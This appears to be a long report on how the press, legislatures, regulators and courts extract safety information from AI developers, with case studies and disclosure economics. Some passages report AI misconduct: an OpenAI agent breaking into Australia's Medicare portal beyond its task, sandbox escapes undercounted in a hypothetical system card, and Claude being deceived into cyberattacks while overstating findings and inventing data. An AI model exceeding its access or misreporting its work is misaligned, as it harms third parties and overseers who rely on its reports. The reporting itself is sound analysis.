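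The test is the strongest evidence in the Muse coverage because it doesn't depend on a leaker's honesty or on Meta's admission. It shows that the Signal reminder was probably not a hallucination. It also makes Meta's point about employee versions less persuasive, since outsiders would presumably have been using the public app. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances Muse showed people were someone else's data, which would be a privacy breach, or were invented, which would make the message false.

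### Two earlier leaks and their effects

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers far less time to check its models. The article, Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), relied on eight people familiar with the tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

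OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. It did not deny that testers had less time, but it disputed whether this made the testing worse, and eight unnamed people could not settle that question. The article made the issue public but did not delay the release of o3, which came five days later. METR, a named organisation, partly supported the unnamed testers' account when it wrote in its evaluation of o3 that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time".

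Reuters had stronger evidence and a clearer effect in August 2025. Horwitz's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, offer false medical info* (2025) drew on Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages that permitted romantic conversations with children.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. But according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

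The reporter's question led Meta to change the rules before the story appeared. Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry the day after publication, and two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. But Meta had declined to give Reuters the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new rules.

### What protects employees who talk

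Much of this reporting depends on employees, and OpenAI's exit agreements show how a company can discourage them from speaking. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

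OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Altman then acknowledged that the exit documents had contained such a provision, apologised and said he had not known about it. Days later, Vox published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, but he may not have read the relevant clauses.

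Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where the promise had been mutual. The reporting had revealed the ban and changed the company's practice. It also showed that the lack of public criticism from former staff had been poor evidence that they had no concerns.

Employees who are free to criticise their company normally still have a duty to keep its information confidential, and the company may dismiss or sue them if they give its documents to a reporter. For many sources, the main practical protection is that the reporter won't name them. California's shield law protects journalists from being held in contempt of court for refusing to identify a source, but a company may still be able to work out who leaked a document that only a few people had opened.

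California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to journalists. Late amendments narrowed the law's main protections to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. A Muse engineer who took evidence of a security flaw to 404 Media could not rely on the law's protections.

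European law goes further, because the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and can protect someone who goes public. Usually, the person must first have reported the problem to the authorities and seen no adequate action. They can go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success. The rules apply to reports of breaches of the law, so an employee who reveals a worrying test result may not be protected if it doesn't involve a breach.

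## What do lawmakers, regulators and courts obtain?

Unlike journalists, some public authorities can force a company to answer. But those with strong powers often have to keep the answers confidential, while a parliamentary hearing with little power to compel answers may be broadcast live. The table lists the main tools from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Cost of refusing | Cost of a false answer | What the public sees |
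|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from lawmakers | Criticism | Usually embarrassment; lying to a US congressional investigation can be a crime | The reply, if either side publishes it |
| Invitation to testify | Criticism, possibly followed by a summons | Possible contempt of parliament | Usually the whole session |
| Binding request under the EU's AI Act | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | Nothing by default |
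| Subpoena from Congress | Up to a year in prison and a fine, if prosecutors take up the case | Up to five years in prison | Whatever the committee releases |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | Penalties from the judge, up to losing the case | Prosecution for perjury if the answer was under oath | What the parties file openly or use at trial |

### A letter about a late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

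In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The commitments included being open about how outsiders, including governments, take part in safety testing. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter.

Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute was among the model's outside testers. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. But it told Time that it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March.

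The date was the most useful part of the reply because it showed that the government's testers could not have influenced Google's decision to release the model. A reader of Google's first statement might easily have assumed they had. The late access does not prove that Google broke the Seoul commitments, which don't clearly promise governments a test before release. The letter alone could not have forced Google to give the date, but it led to a news story, and Google gave the date in answer to a reporter's questions.

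### Invitations that companies can decline

In early 2025, Google and OpenAI declined to attend a joint session of two House of Commons committees on AI and copyright, citing an open government consultation. According to Screen Daily's *Google and OpenAI urged to respond to UK government consultation*, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, then sent each company four written questions, with about three weeks to reply. A Commons committee can issue a formal summons, but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666.

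Companies have more reason to attend when they want to reassure the public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent executives to a Commons committee on business and science in October 2026. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the MPs that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This mostly repeated an earlier, more precise account of the model's faults that Saachi Jain had given the Wall Street Journal.

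The MPs learned more when they asked what the companies would do if British intelligence or the AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Anthropic said it would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. OpenAI said it would investigate at once and could stop training or deployment if it controlled the model. Both companies acknowledged that they do not always have that control when another firm hosts their models, which limits any promise to shut down a dangerous model.

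### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

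Australia's government learned of this slowly. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister later released:

- On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Australia, the agent broke in.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally.
- On 1 September, Sam Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister. Marles later said that Altman did not mention it.
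- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public, as Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported.

OpenAI explained itself before any lawmaker could question it. It apologised on 29 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). It also said it had meant to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026)).

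Parliament's joint committee on AI held its hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The table compares Kwon's main answers with what OpenAI had already said.

| What Kwon told the committee | Was it already public? | Result |
|---|---|---|
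| OpenAI was sorry | Yes, since 29 September | Repetition |
| OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts | Yes, in OpenAI's written account | Repetition |
| Staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff | Apparently not | New fact |
| The break-in might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not sent its email | Apparently not | New fact |
| A "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now goes to improving alignment | Apparently not | New fact |
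| OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites | Apparently not | New fact, resting only on OpenAI's word |
| He did not believe staff had used AI to write the email | Apparently not | A new claim, which a later report contradicted |

The figure for computing power has the widest significance because it concerns how much OpenAI devotes to alignment compared with everything else. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling highly capable AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much. Kwon's figure is hard to compare with that promise because it is a share of all the company's computing power and depends on what OpenAI counts as alignment work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the share had "substantially increased", but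 does not give the earlier share.

Kwon also said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 84 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email, although it is unclear from KBC's account whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. The New South Wales government can check the claim against its own records.

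The same committee questioned Anthropic, whose head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites. The search was much larger than the one Anthropic had described in July. Orr's statement was still an attestation, since nobody outside the company had repeated the search.

### A wrong answer and some later documents

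Aaron Violi, an opposition member of the committee, asked Kwon whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to draft their email to Services Australia. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. According to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, the Guardian then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the email, including its wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed and sent it.

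The report relied on an unnamed source, Kwon had made clear that he was unsure, and who drafted an email matters little for safety. But because he answered in public, a reporter had a definite claim to check. If he had given the same answer in a confidential letter, the Guardian's source might never have known that it needed correcting.

The penalties for misleading Australia's parliament are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Under a 1987 law, either house can fine a company up to 25,000 Australian dollars for contempt and imprison a person for up to six months. The same law generally stops courts from using testimony to parliament as evidence against the witness, so Kwon could admit that OpenAI had acted badly without giving a future opponent a confession to use in court.

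The inquiry has since published an answer from the Australian Federal Police, who said they had not begun a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is new information about the authorities, but it does not establish whether OpenAI broke the law.

More information came out through another channel on 23 November, when the minister Katy Gallagher released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in response to a request from Senator Fatima Payman. According to the documents, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, which supported the company's claim that it had found out in mid-August. They also showed that the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI could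 not have told the committee much about that second delay, because it took place inside the government.

The government also ran its own rapid review. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations from the review but not the findings, including those about OpenAI's agent. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

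One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese has promised legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can fine developers and test their models. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

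### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union already has a stronger tool in Article 91 of its AI Act, which allows the European Commission to demand information from any company that provides a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office may hold an informal dialogue with the company before the Commission sends a request. In the request, the Commission states its legal basis and purpose, specifies the information it wants, sets a deadline and warns of the possible fines. It can ask for the technical documents the Act requires companies to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether a company is complying. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request.

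Under Article 101, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for deliberately or negligently ignoring a request, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The rule on incomplete answers matters most for safety, because a company can mislead people without saying anything false, as OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack showed. A reply like that to the Commission could lead to a fine, but Article 91 would not cover a press release with the same gap.

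These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission made its first requests that month. Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish its questions or the companies' answers. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. EU law gives people a general right to ask for official documents, but the Commission can refuse if publication would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

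Suppose the invented company Calder reports two escapes from a sandbox in its system card, and the Commission demands Calder's logs and counts nine. The Commission could tell Calder to improve its safeguards and, in a serious case, restrict or withdraw the model. This might make the public safer. But anyone who read the system card, including an outside researcher who relied on its number, would still believe that there had been two escapes.

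There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full answer might describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed, and companies would resist every request more strongly if they expected rivals to read the replies. But those reasons apply much less to the number of incidents or the date of a test, which the Commission could publish without revealing much of value to a competitor.

California has made a similar choice in SB 53, which exempts companies' incident reports and their summaries of the risks of using their models internally from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymizes the incident details. Readers will see roughly what kinds of incident occurred but may not be able to tell which company had them.

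A regulator can also require publication as part of a settlement. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says these agreements require OpenAI to publish annual reports on its progress toward its mission, and wrote in September that the first was due soon. OpenAI will write the reports itself, so they will have the same basic weakness as a system card, but it cannot stop publishing them on its own decision.

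### Inquiries in Washington

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and competition, can order a company to answer written questions even when it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children. A company that ignores an order faces daily penalties and possibly a court case.

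The FTC sometimes publishes a study based on companies' answers to its questions. In January 2024, it ordered five companies to explain the large investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, its staff published a report on the deals but did not publish the companies' replies.

When the Federal Trade Commission suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It sent one to OpenAI in 2023, asking about a leak of users' data and false statements ChatGPT had made about people. The Washington Post obtained and published the demand, so outsiders could read its 20 pages of detailed questions but not OpenAI's answers.

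The latest FTC investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September 2026, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The agency had therefore been investigating for at least about ten weeks before it publicly confirmed this.

A Senate inquiry is much more visible. On 9 September, Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman about the attack. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, he asked 16 questions and requested records on how OpenAI handles rogue AI activity, with a deadline of 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and called it "reckless" to continue testing after noticing its agents misbehaving.

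Hawley asked what OpenAI's staff did about the early warnings, a subject the outside investigators had agreed to leave alone. OpenAI had already given its own account in August, so the value of his inquiry depends on whether it produces the underlying records. Because his letter was not a subpoena, OpenAI would have faced no legal penalty for missing the deadline. A false answer would have been riskier, since deliberately lying to a congressional investigation is a federal crime.

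Hawley would need a subpoena to compel OpenAI to hand over the records. If OpenAI refused, the Senate could ask prosecutors to bring a criminal case or ask a court to order compliance. Either could take many months. Even an honest and punctual answer may add nothing to what the company has already published. In 2023, a senator asked OpenAI for a list of its tests for dangerous capabilities and got a copy of the GPT-4 system card (OpenAI's *Questions for the Record* (2023)).

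### Sworn evidence in Musk's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits can uncover more of a company's internal information than any of these inquiries. Before a trial in the United States, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. Much of this material stays confidential at first, but some becomes public when a party files it in court or uses it at trial.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Safety was a side issue, but it came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had put commercial success first.

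The most direct safety evidence concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the board. She said this was not true. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer and later its witness in Sydney, and his account did not match Altman's.

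Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft had earlier released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board evaluated it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 mentions neither the board nor the test in India, but journalists had already reported both stories. The New York Times wrote about the Indian test in June 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. The Wall Street Journal published the story about Altman and the legal department in March 2025. The court therefore mainly obtained confirmation. This is still valuable because Murati was describing her own conversation and could have been prosecuted for lying, which makes her account much more credible than an unnamed source's.

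Witnesses under oath may still be repeating what others told them. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote a 52-page memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". When Musk's lawyers questioned him in October 2025, he said that much of his evidence had come from Murati and that he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. His testimony is therefore strong evidence of what he told the board, but weaker evidence of what Altman did.

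In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The court never had to decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety, so it made no finding on the safety testimony. That testimony came out more than two years after the events, when OpenAI had long since replaced the models in question.

### Allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. If true, this would be a new fact about how the safeguards worked in practice, since the system detected the danger and nobody acted on it.

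The complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a single week. The Washington Post had already reported this in 2024. A complaint contains what one side hopes to prove, so repeating the Post's report in it does not make the report more reliable.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. In its reply to the court that November, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that the family had quoted his conversations selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the judge can compare them with both sides' claims but the public can't. The seal protects private conversations, and the family may want that protection as much as the company does.

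The clearest safety disclosure came outside the court process, before any judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over a document. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a statement acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. This matters for reading system cards because a model that passes a test with one short question may still fail after hours of conversation.

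## When does a question yield something new, and when a repetition?

OpenAI admitted that its safeguards weaken in long conversations before any judge had ordered it to disclose anything, while Mistral left a safety survey unanswered despite repeated requests. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied why some companies disclose information and others don't. Their models concern companies and investors, but they help explain when a question gives a company a reason to reveal something it would rather withhold.

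### Why a company can hide behind silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a company that can't get away with lying will end up revealing everything, even bad news. Suppose every AI developer has run the same safety test, where a higher score means a safer model and all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. If nobody publishes, readers assume each developer scored the average, 50. Every developer that scored above 50 then gains by publishing.

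Readers know that the silent developers all scored below 50, so they lower their estimate of those developers' scores to 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too, which lowers the estimate again. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

The argument depends on readers being able to check a published score and treating silence as bad news. It also implies that AI developers would be far more open than they are. Robert Verrecchia offered one explanation in 1983: disclosure can harm a developer because competitors may learn from it. Suppose publishing a score does a developer as much harm as losing 10 points. Developers that scored below 20 then stay silent, because readers assume the silent ones scored 10 on average, and publishing a score of 20 would also leave a developer with the equivalent of 10. A fifth of the scores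 stay secret, although everyone knows they exist.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information whose release would not affect future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. His explanation was that outsiders often can't tell whether a manager has anything to disclose.

Suppose only 50 of 100 developers ran the safety test. Readers can't tell a developer that didn't run the test from one that is hiding its score, so they give every silent developer the same estimated score, t. Developers that ran the test publish their score if it is above t and stay silent if it is below.

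The silent group contains the 50 developers with no score, whose models readers expect to be average, at 50. It also contains the developers that scored below t. There are t/2 of these, and their average score is also t/2. The estimate for a silent developer has to equal the average of the whole group:

t = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (50 + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41.4. About 29 developers publish a score and 21 hide one. A developer that scored 5 gets the same estimate as one that never ran the test, and both look only slightly worse than average. The table shows what happens if more developers run the test, or if someone asks them whether they ran it.

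| Situation | Estimate for a silent developer | Scores hidden | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 100 developers ran the test | 41.4 | 21 of 50 | 29% |
| Nine in ten ran it | 24.0 | 22 of 90 | 68% |
| Half ran it, and all truthfully answer whether they did | 0 after admitting to a test; 50 after denying one | None | None |

When a test becomes standard practice, a developer that publishes no score for it looks much more suspicious. Some developers still hide their scores, because a few of those that publish nothing really have nothing to report, and readers can't tell the two groups apart.

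If developers are asked whether they ran the test and all answer truthfully, those that ran it but withhold the score can no longer be mistaken for those that never ran it. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning then applies to them, and t falls to zero. Every developer that ran the test therefore discloses its score, even though it was asked only whether it ran the test.

This argument fails if developers can lie safely. A developer that scored 5 would look much better if it denied having run the test, because readers would then estimate its score at 50. The argument also fails if nobody notices a refusal, because a developer that ignores the question can still pass for an untested one. Finally, it fails if a developer is penalized for admitting that it ran no test. A company that skipped a test it had promised to run may prefer not to answer, so readers can't assume that every silent company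 is hiding a score.

Asking the question also doesn't remove the harm from disclosure that Verrecchia described. If publishing does as much harm as losing 10 points, developers below 20 will admit to the test and withhold the result. The questioner then has to ask for something less harmful to disclose, such as the number of incidents without the technical details.

A developer can also word its answer so carefully that the facts remain unclear. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any techniques that would drastically improve a model's performance, but did not say whether there were any.

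The model also relies on every developer wanting a high score, which isn't always true of tests for dangerous abilities. A company may want customers to think its AI is very good at finding security flaws and regulators to think it is harmless. Outsiders then can't be sure which result the company would prefer to hide.

### Evidence from earnings calls

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on earnings calls, which listed companies usually hold every quarter. Managers read out prepared remarks and then take questions from financial analysts. Transcripts exist for thousands of calls, and share price movements give some idea of whether investors learned anything.

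*What Makes Conference Calls Useful*, by Matsumoto, Pronk and Roelofsen (2011), covers more than 10,000 call transcripts. Both the prepared remarks and the questions gave investors information beyond the press release. When a company had performed poorly, managers disclosed more in their prepared remarks, but the questions still brought out relatively more information. This suggests that questions help most when a company has bad news.

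Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, estimated that managers gave non-answers to about 11% of analysts' questions, a rate that was similar across industries. They built their measure by analysing nearly 1,800 responses from calls between 2003 and 2016, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*. The measure detects explicit non-answers, so it probably misses cases where managers talk fluently about something else.

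Non-answers were more likely when a question was negative, uncertain or complex, or asked for more detail. Gow and colleagues also linked non-answers to questions about proprietary information, especially where competition was intense. That fits Verrecchia's explanation, since a competitor can do more with the answer. In an earlier draft, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) reported that companies were more willing to disclose before raising capital, when they need investors' trust.

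Refusing to answer questions seems to lower a company's share price. Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* describes a study of 1.2 million answers in which share prices fell shortly after managers dodged questions or gave muddled replies. *Let me get back to you* (2022) identified 1,364 three-word phrases that signal a non-answer, and linked non-answers to lower returns and larger expected swings in the share price.

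Investors also reacted badly to earnings calls on which nobody asked a question. IR Impact's *Earnings calls without questions can hurt stock price* (2014) describes a study of calls between 2002 and 2010. Companies' next-day returns were 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower after calls without questions than after calls with them. The reaction could be milder if the managers' presentation had already covered what analysts wanted to know.

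Evasion itself may not have moved these prices. A company in trouble attracts hostile questions, has more reason to avoid them, and may lose value anyway. Some managers also decline to answer because they don't have the figure.

AI developers resemble these companies in one important way. They compete fiercely, and they disclosed little in the transparency index about proprietary matters such as training data. But a financial analyst has advantages that someone asking about safety lacks:

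- Investors can punish an evasive company within minutes by selling its shares. Anthropic was still private when it testified to Congress in December 2025. Google and Meta do have a share price, but a vague answer about a sandbox escape may hardly affect it, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who own no shares.
- Companies publish financial results every quarter, and auditors check their annual accounts, so a false answer about sales is likely to come out. A false answer about a safety test may never come out if only the company has the records.
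- Under a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure, a listed company that gives important information to selected investors generally has to give it to everyone. OpenAI could give METR confidential information without publishing it.

Even with this rule, companies voluntarily provide much of what investors rely on, as Zakolyukina, Gow and Larcker (2019) point out in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*. The earnings-call studies are therefore a better guide to which questions companies avoid than to how often AI developers will answer.

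### Anthropic's answers to Congress

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It described the attacks in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and in a shorter summary on its website. The hackers convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security testing and gave it tasks that each looked harmless. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data.

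Thirteen days later, the US House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025) reported. In its letter (2025), the committee relied on Anthropic's own account of the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, appeared in Amodei's place on 17 December. He testified under oath alongside witnesses from Google, a quantum security company and an investment firm.

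The committee's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lets readers compare Graham's statements with the November report. A statement counts as new here if it is in neither the report nor the summary. This test is looser than the one used so far, because Anthropic may have given some of these facts to reporters in the five weeks before the hearing.

Graham's written statement, which he had prepared in advance, contains several additions:

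- Anthropic had detected the attack within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm.
- By a preliminary estimate, Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team.
- The hackers had used many accounts and routed their activity through a network that hid where it came from.
- Anthropic had shared technical traces of the attack with other leading AI developers, under existing agreements.
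- Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state partly because the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed China's national holidays. The hidden network and the choice of targets also pointed to China.

The evidence about China is the most useful addition. In its website summary, Anthropic had expressed "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored but had not explained why. Readers could now judge the reasoning, though they still had to trust Anthropic's description of what it had seen.

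Committee members then questioned the witnesses in five-minute turns. The table sorts Graham's answers to the main questions about the attack and about sharing information on such attacks, plus one answer he gave in writing after the hearing. An answer counts as a repetition if it repeats either the November report or the statement he had submitted for the hearing.

| Question | Graham's answer | Result |
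|---|---|---|
| Andy Ogles: Is this an early warning, and where are the gaps in our defences? | State hackers are now using these models; test models, share intelligence and equip defenders | Repetition |
| Ogles: How could competing companies share information in practice? | It is very important that they do | Non-answer |
| Josh Brecheen: What would improve the sharing of intelligence? | Fast, secure channels, in use before an attack | Repetition |
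| Brecheen: Which part of Homeland Security should we thank for working with you? | He was no expert on the department's parts but would follow up | Non-answer |
| Seth Magaziner: Why did detection take about two weeks? | The hackers hid their network, split up the work and deceived the model | Repetition |
| Magaziner: How will you detect the next attack faster? | He did not address this | Non-answer |
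| Morgan Luttrell: Did a person or software find the attack? | Software raised the alarm, then people investigated | Repetition |
| Luttrell: What happens when AI removes the human element you needed to find it? | He was optimistic about using AI for defence | Non-answer |
| Luttrell: Are the attackers still lying in wait? | Nobody had broken into Anthropic itself; sophisticated attackers are preparing for the next model | Repetition, then a new claim |
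| Dale Strong: What can Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA, see of these incidents? | He was not familiar with what they could see | Non-answer |
| Troy Carter: Is intelligence sharing happening at a rate you are comfortable with? | It should always be faster | Non-answer |
| James Walkinshaw, in writing: How can AI safety keep up with quantum computing? | Three recommendations from his testimony | Repetition |

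Of the twelve answers, six are non-answers, five are repetitions, and one repeats a known fact before making a new claim. None is a correction or a confirmation. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, Graham's reply to Carter implies that sharing was too slow, although he didn't say how fast it was. His explanations of the delay and of how Anthropic found the attack would also contain new information if compared with the November report alone, but he had already given the committee that information in his written statement.

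The invitation to testify produced more new information than the questions did, because it led Anthropic to write a second, fuller account of the attack. On earnings calls, by contrast, questions were relatively more informative when a company had bad news.

Graham may not have known some of the answers. He leads a team that tests what models can do, and a different team, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence, had investigated the attack. Strong's question about Homeland Security suited a committee that oversees the department, but Graham couldn't answer it. Anthropic had written in November that it notified "relevant authorities", and after the hearing the public still did not know which US agencies those were. The printed record contains no later reply to Brecheen.

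The one new claim in the answers is potentially serious. Graham said it was "very clear" that sophisticated attackers were already preparing for the next model. In November, Anthropic had only predicted that more attackers would adopt these methods. No member asked what made this clear to him, so readers can't tell whether he was reporting evidence or giving an opinion.

Nobody asked Graham the obvious question of whether any of the campaign's victims was American. Magaziner described the campaign as an attack on US organisations, and Michael Coates, the witness from the investment firm, wrote that it had hit multiple targets across the United States, citing Anthropic's report. But Anthropic had written only that the targets were in several countries, and Graham described them in his statement as "foreign governments and global companies".

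Nobody asked which version of Claude the hackers used, either, and Anthropic had not named it in the report, the summary or Graham's statement. Readers need to know the version to find the right system card and check whether the company's own tests had given any warning of what the model could do.

Luttrell nearly raised another important gap when he asked whether the attackers were lying in wait. He seemed to mean inside Anthropic's own systems, and Graham answered accordingly. But Anthropic had reported evidence that the hackers passed their access to victims' networks on to other teams. The hearing did not settle the more urgent question of whether those teams still had that access.

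### What makes a question productive

Specific questions are the most likely to produce a fact. Luttrell got a clear reply when he asked whether a person or software had found the attack, while Ogles's broad question about gaps in defence let Graham repeat his recommendations. On earnings calls, requests for greater detail are also more likely to draw a non-answer. Specific questions are usually still better, because outsiders can recognise a refusal to give a date or a number more easily than a vague answer to a vague question.

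A question is checkable if at least one other person or organisation knows the answer. If Graham had given the date Anthropic first told a US agency, the agency could have compared it with its own records. Services Australia could do the same with OpenAI's email about Medicare. An answer about how seriously a company takes security can't be checked this way. In the disclosure model, a truthful "no" and a false one look the same unless someone can catch the lie, so being able to check an answer matters as much as getting one.

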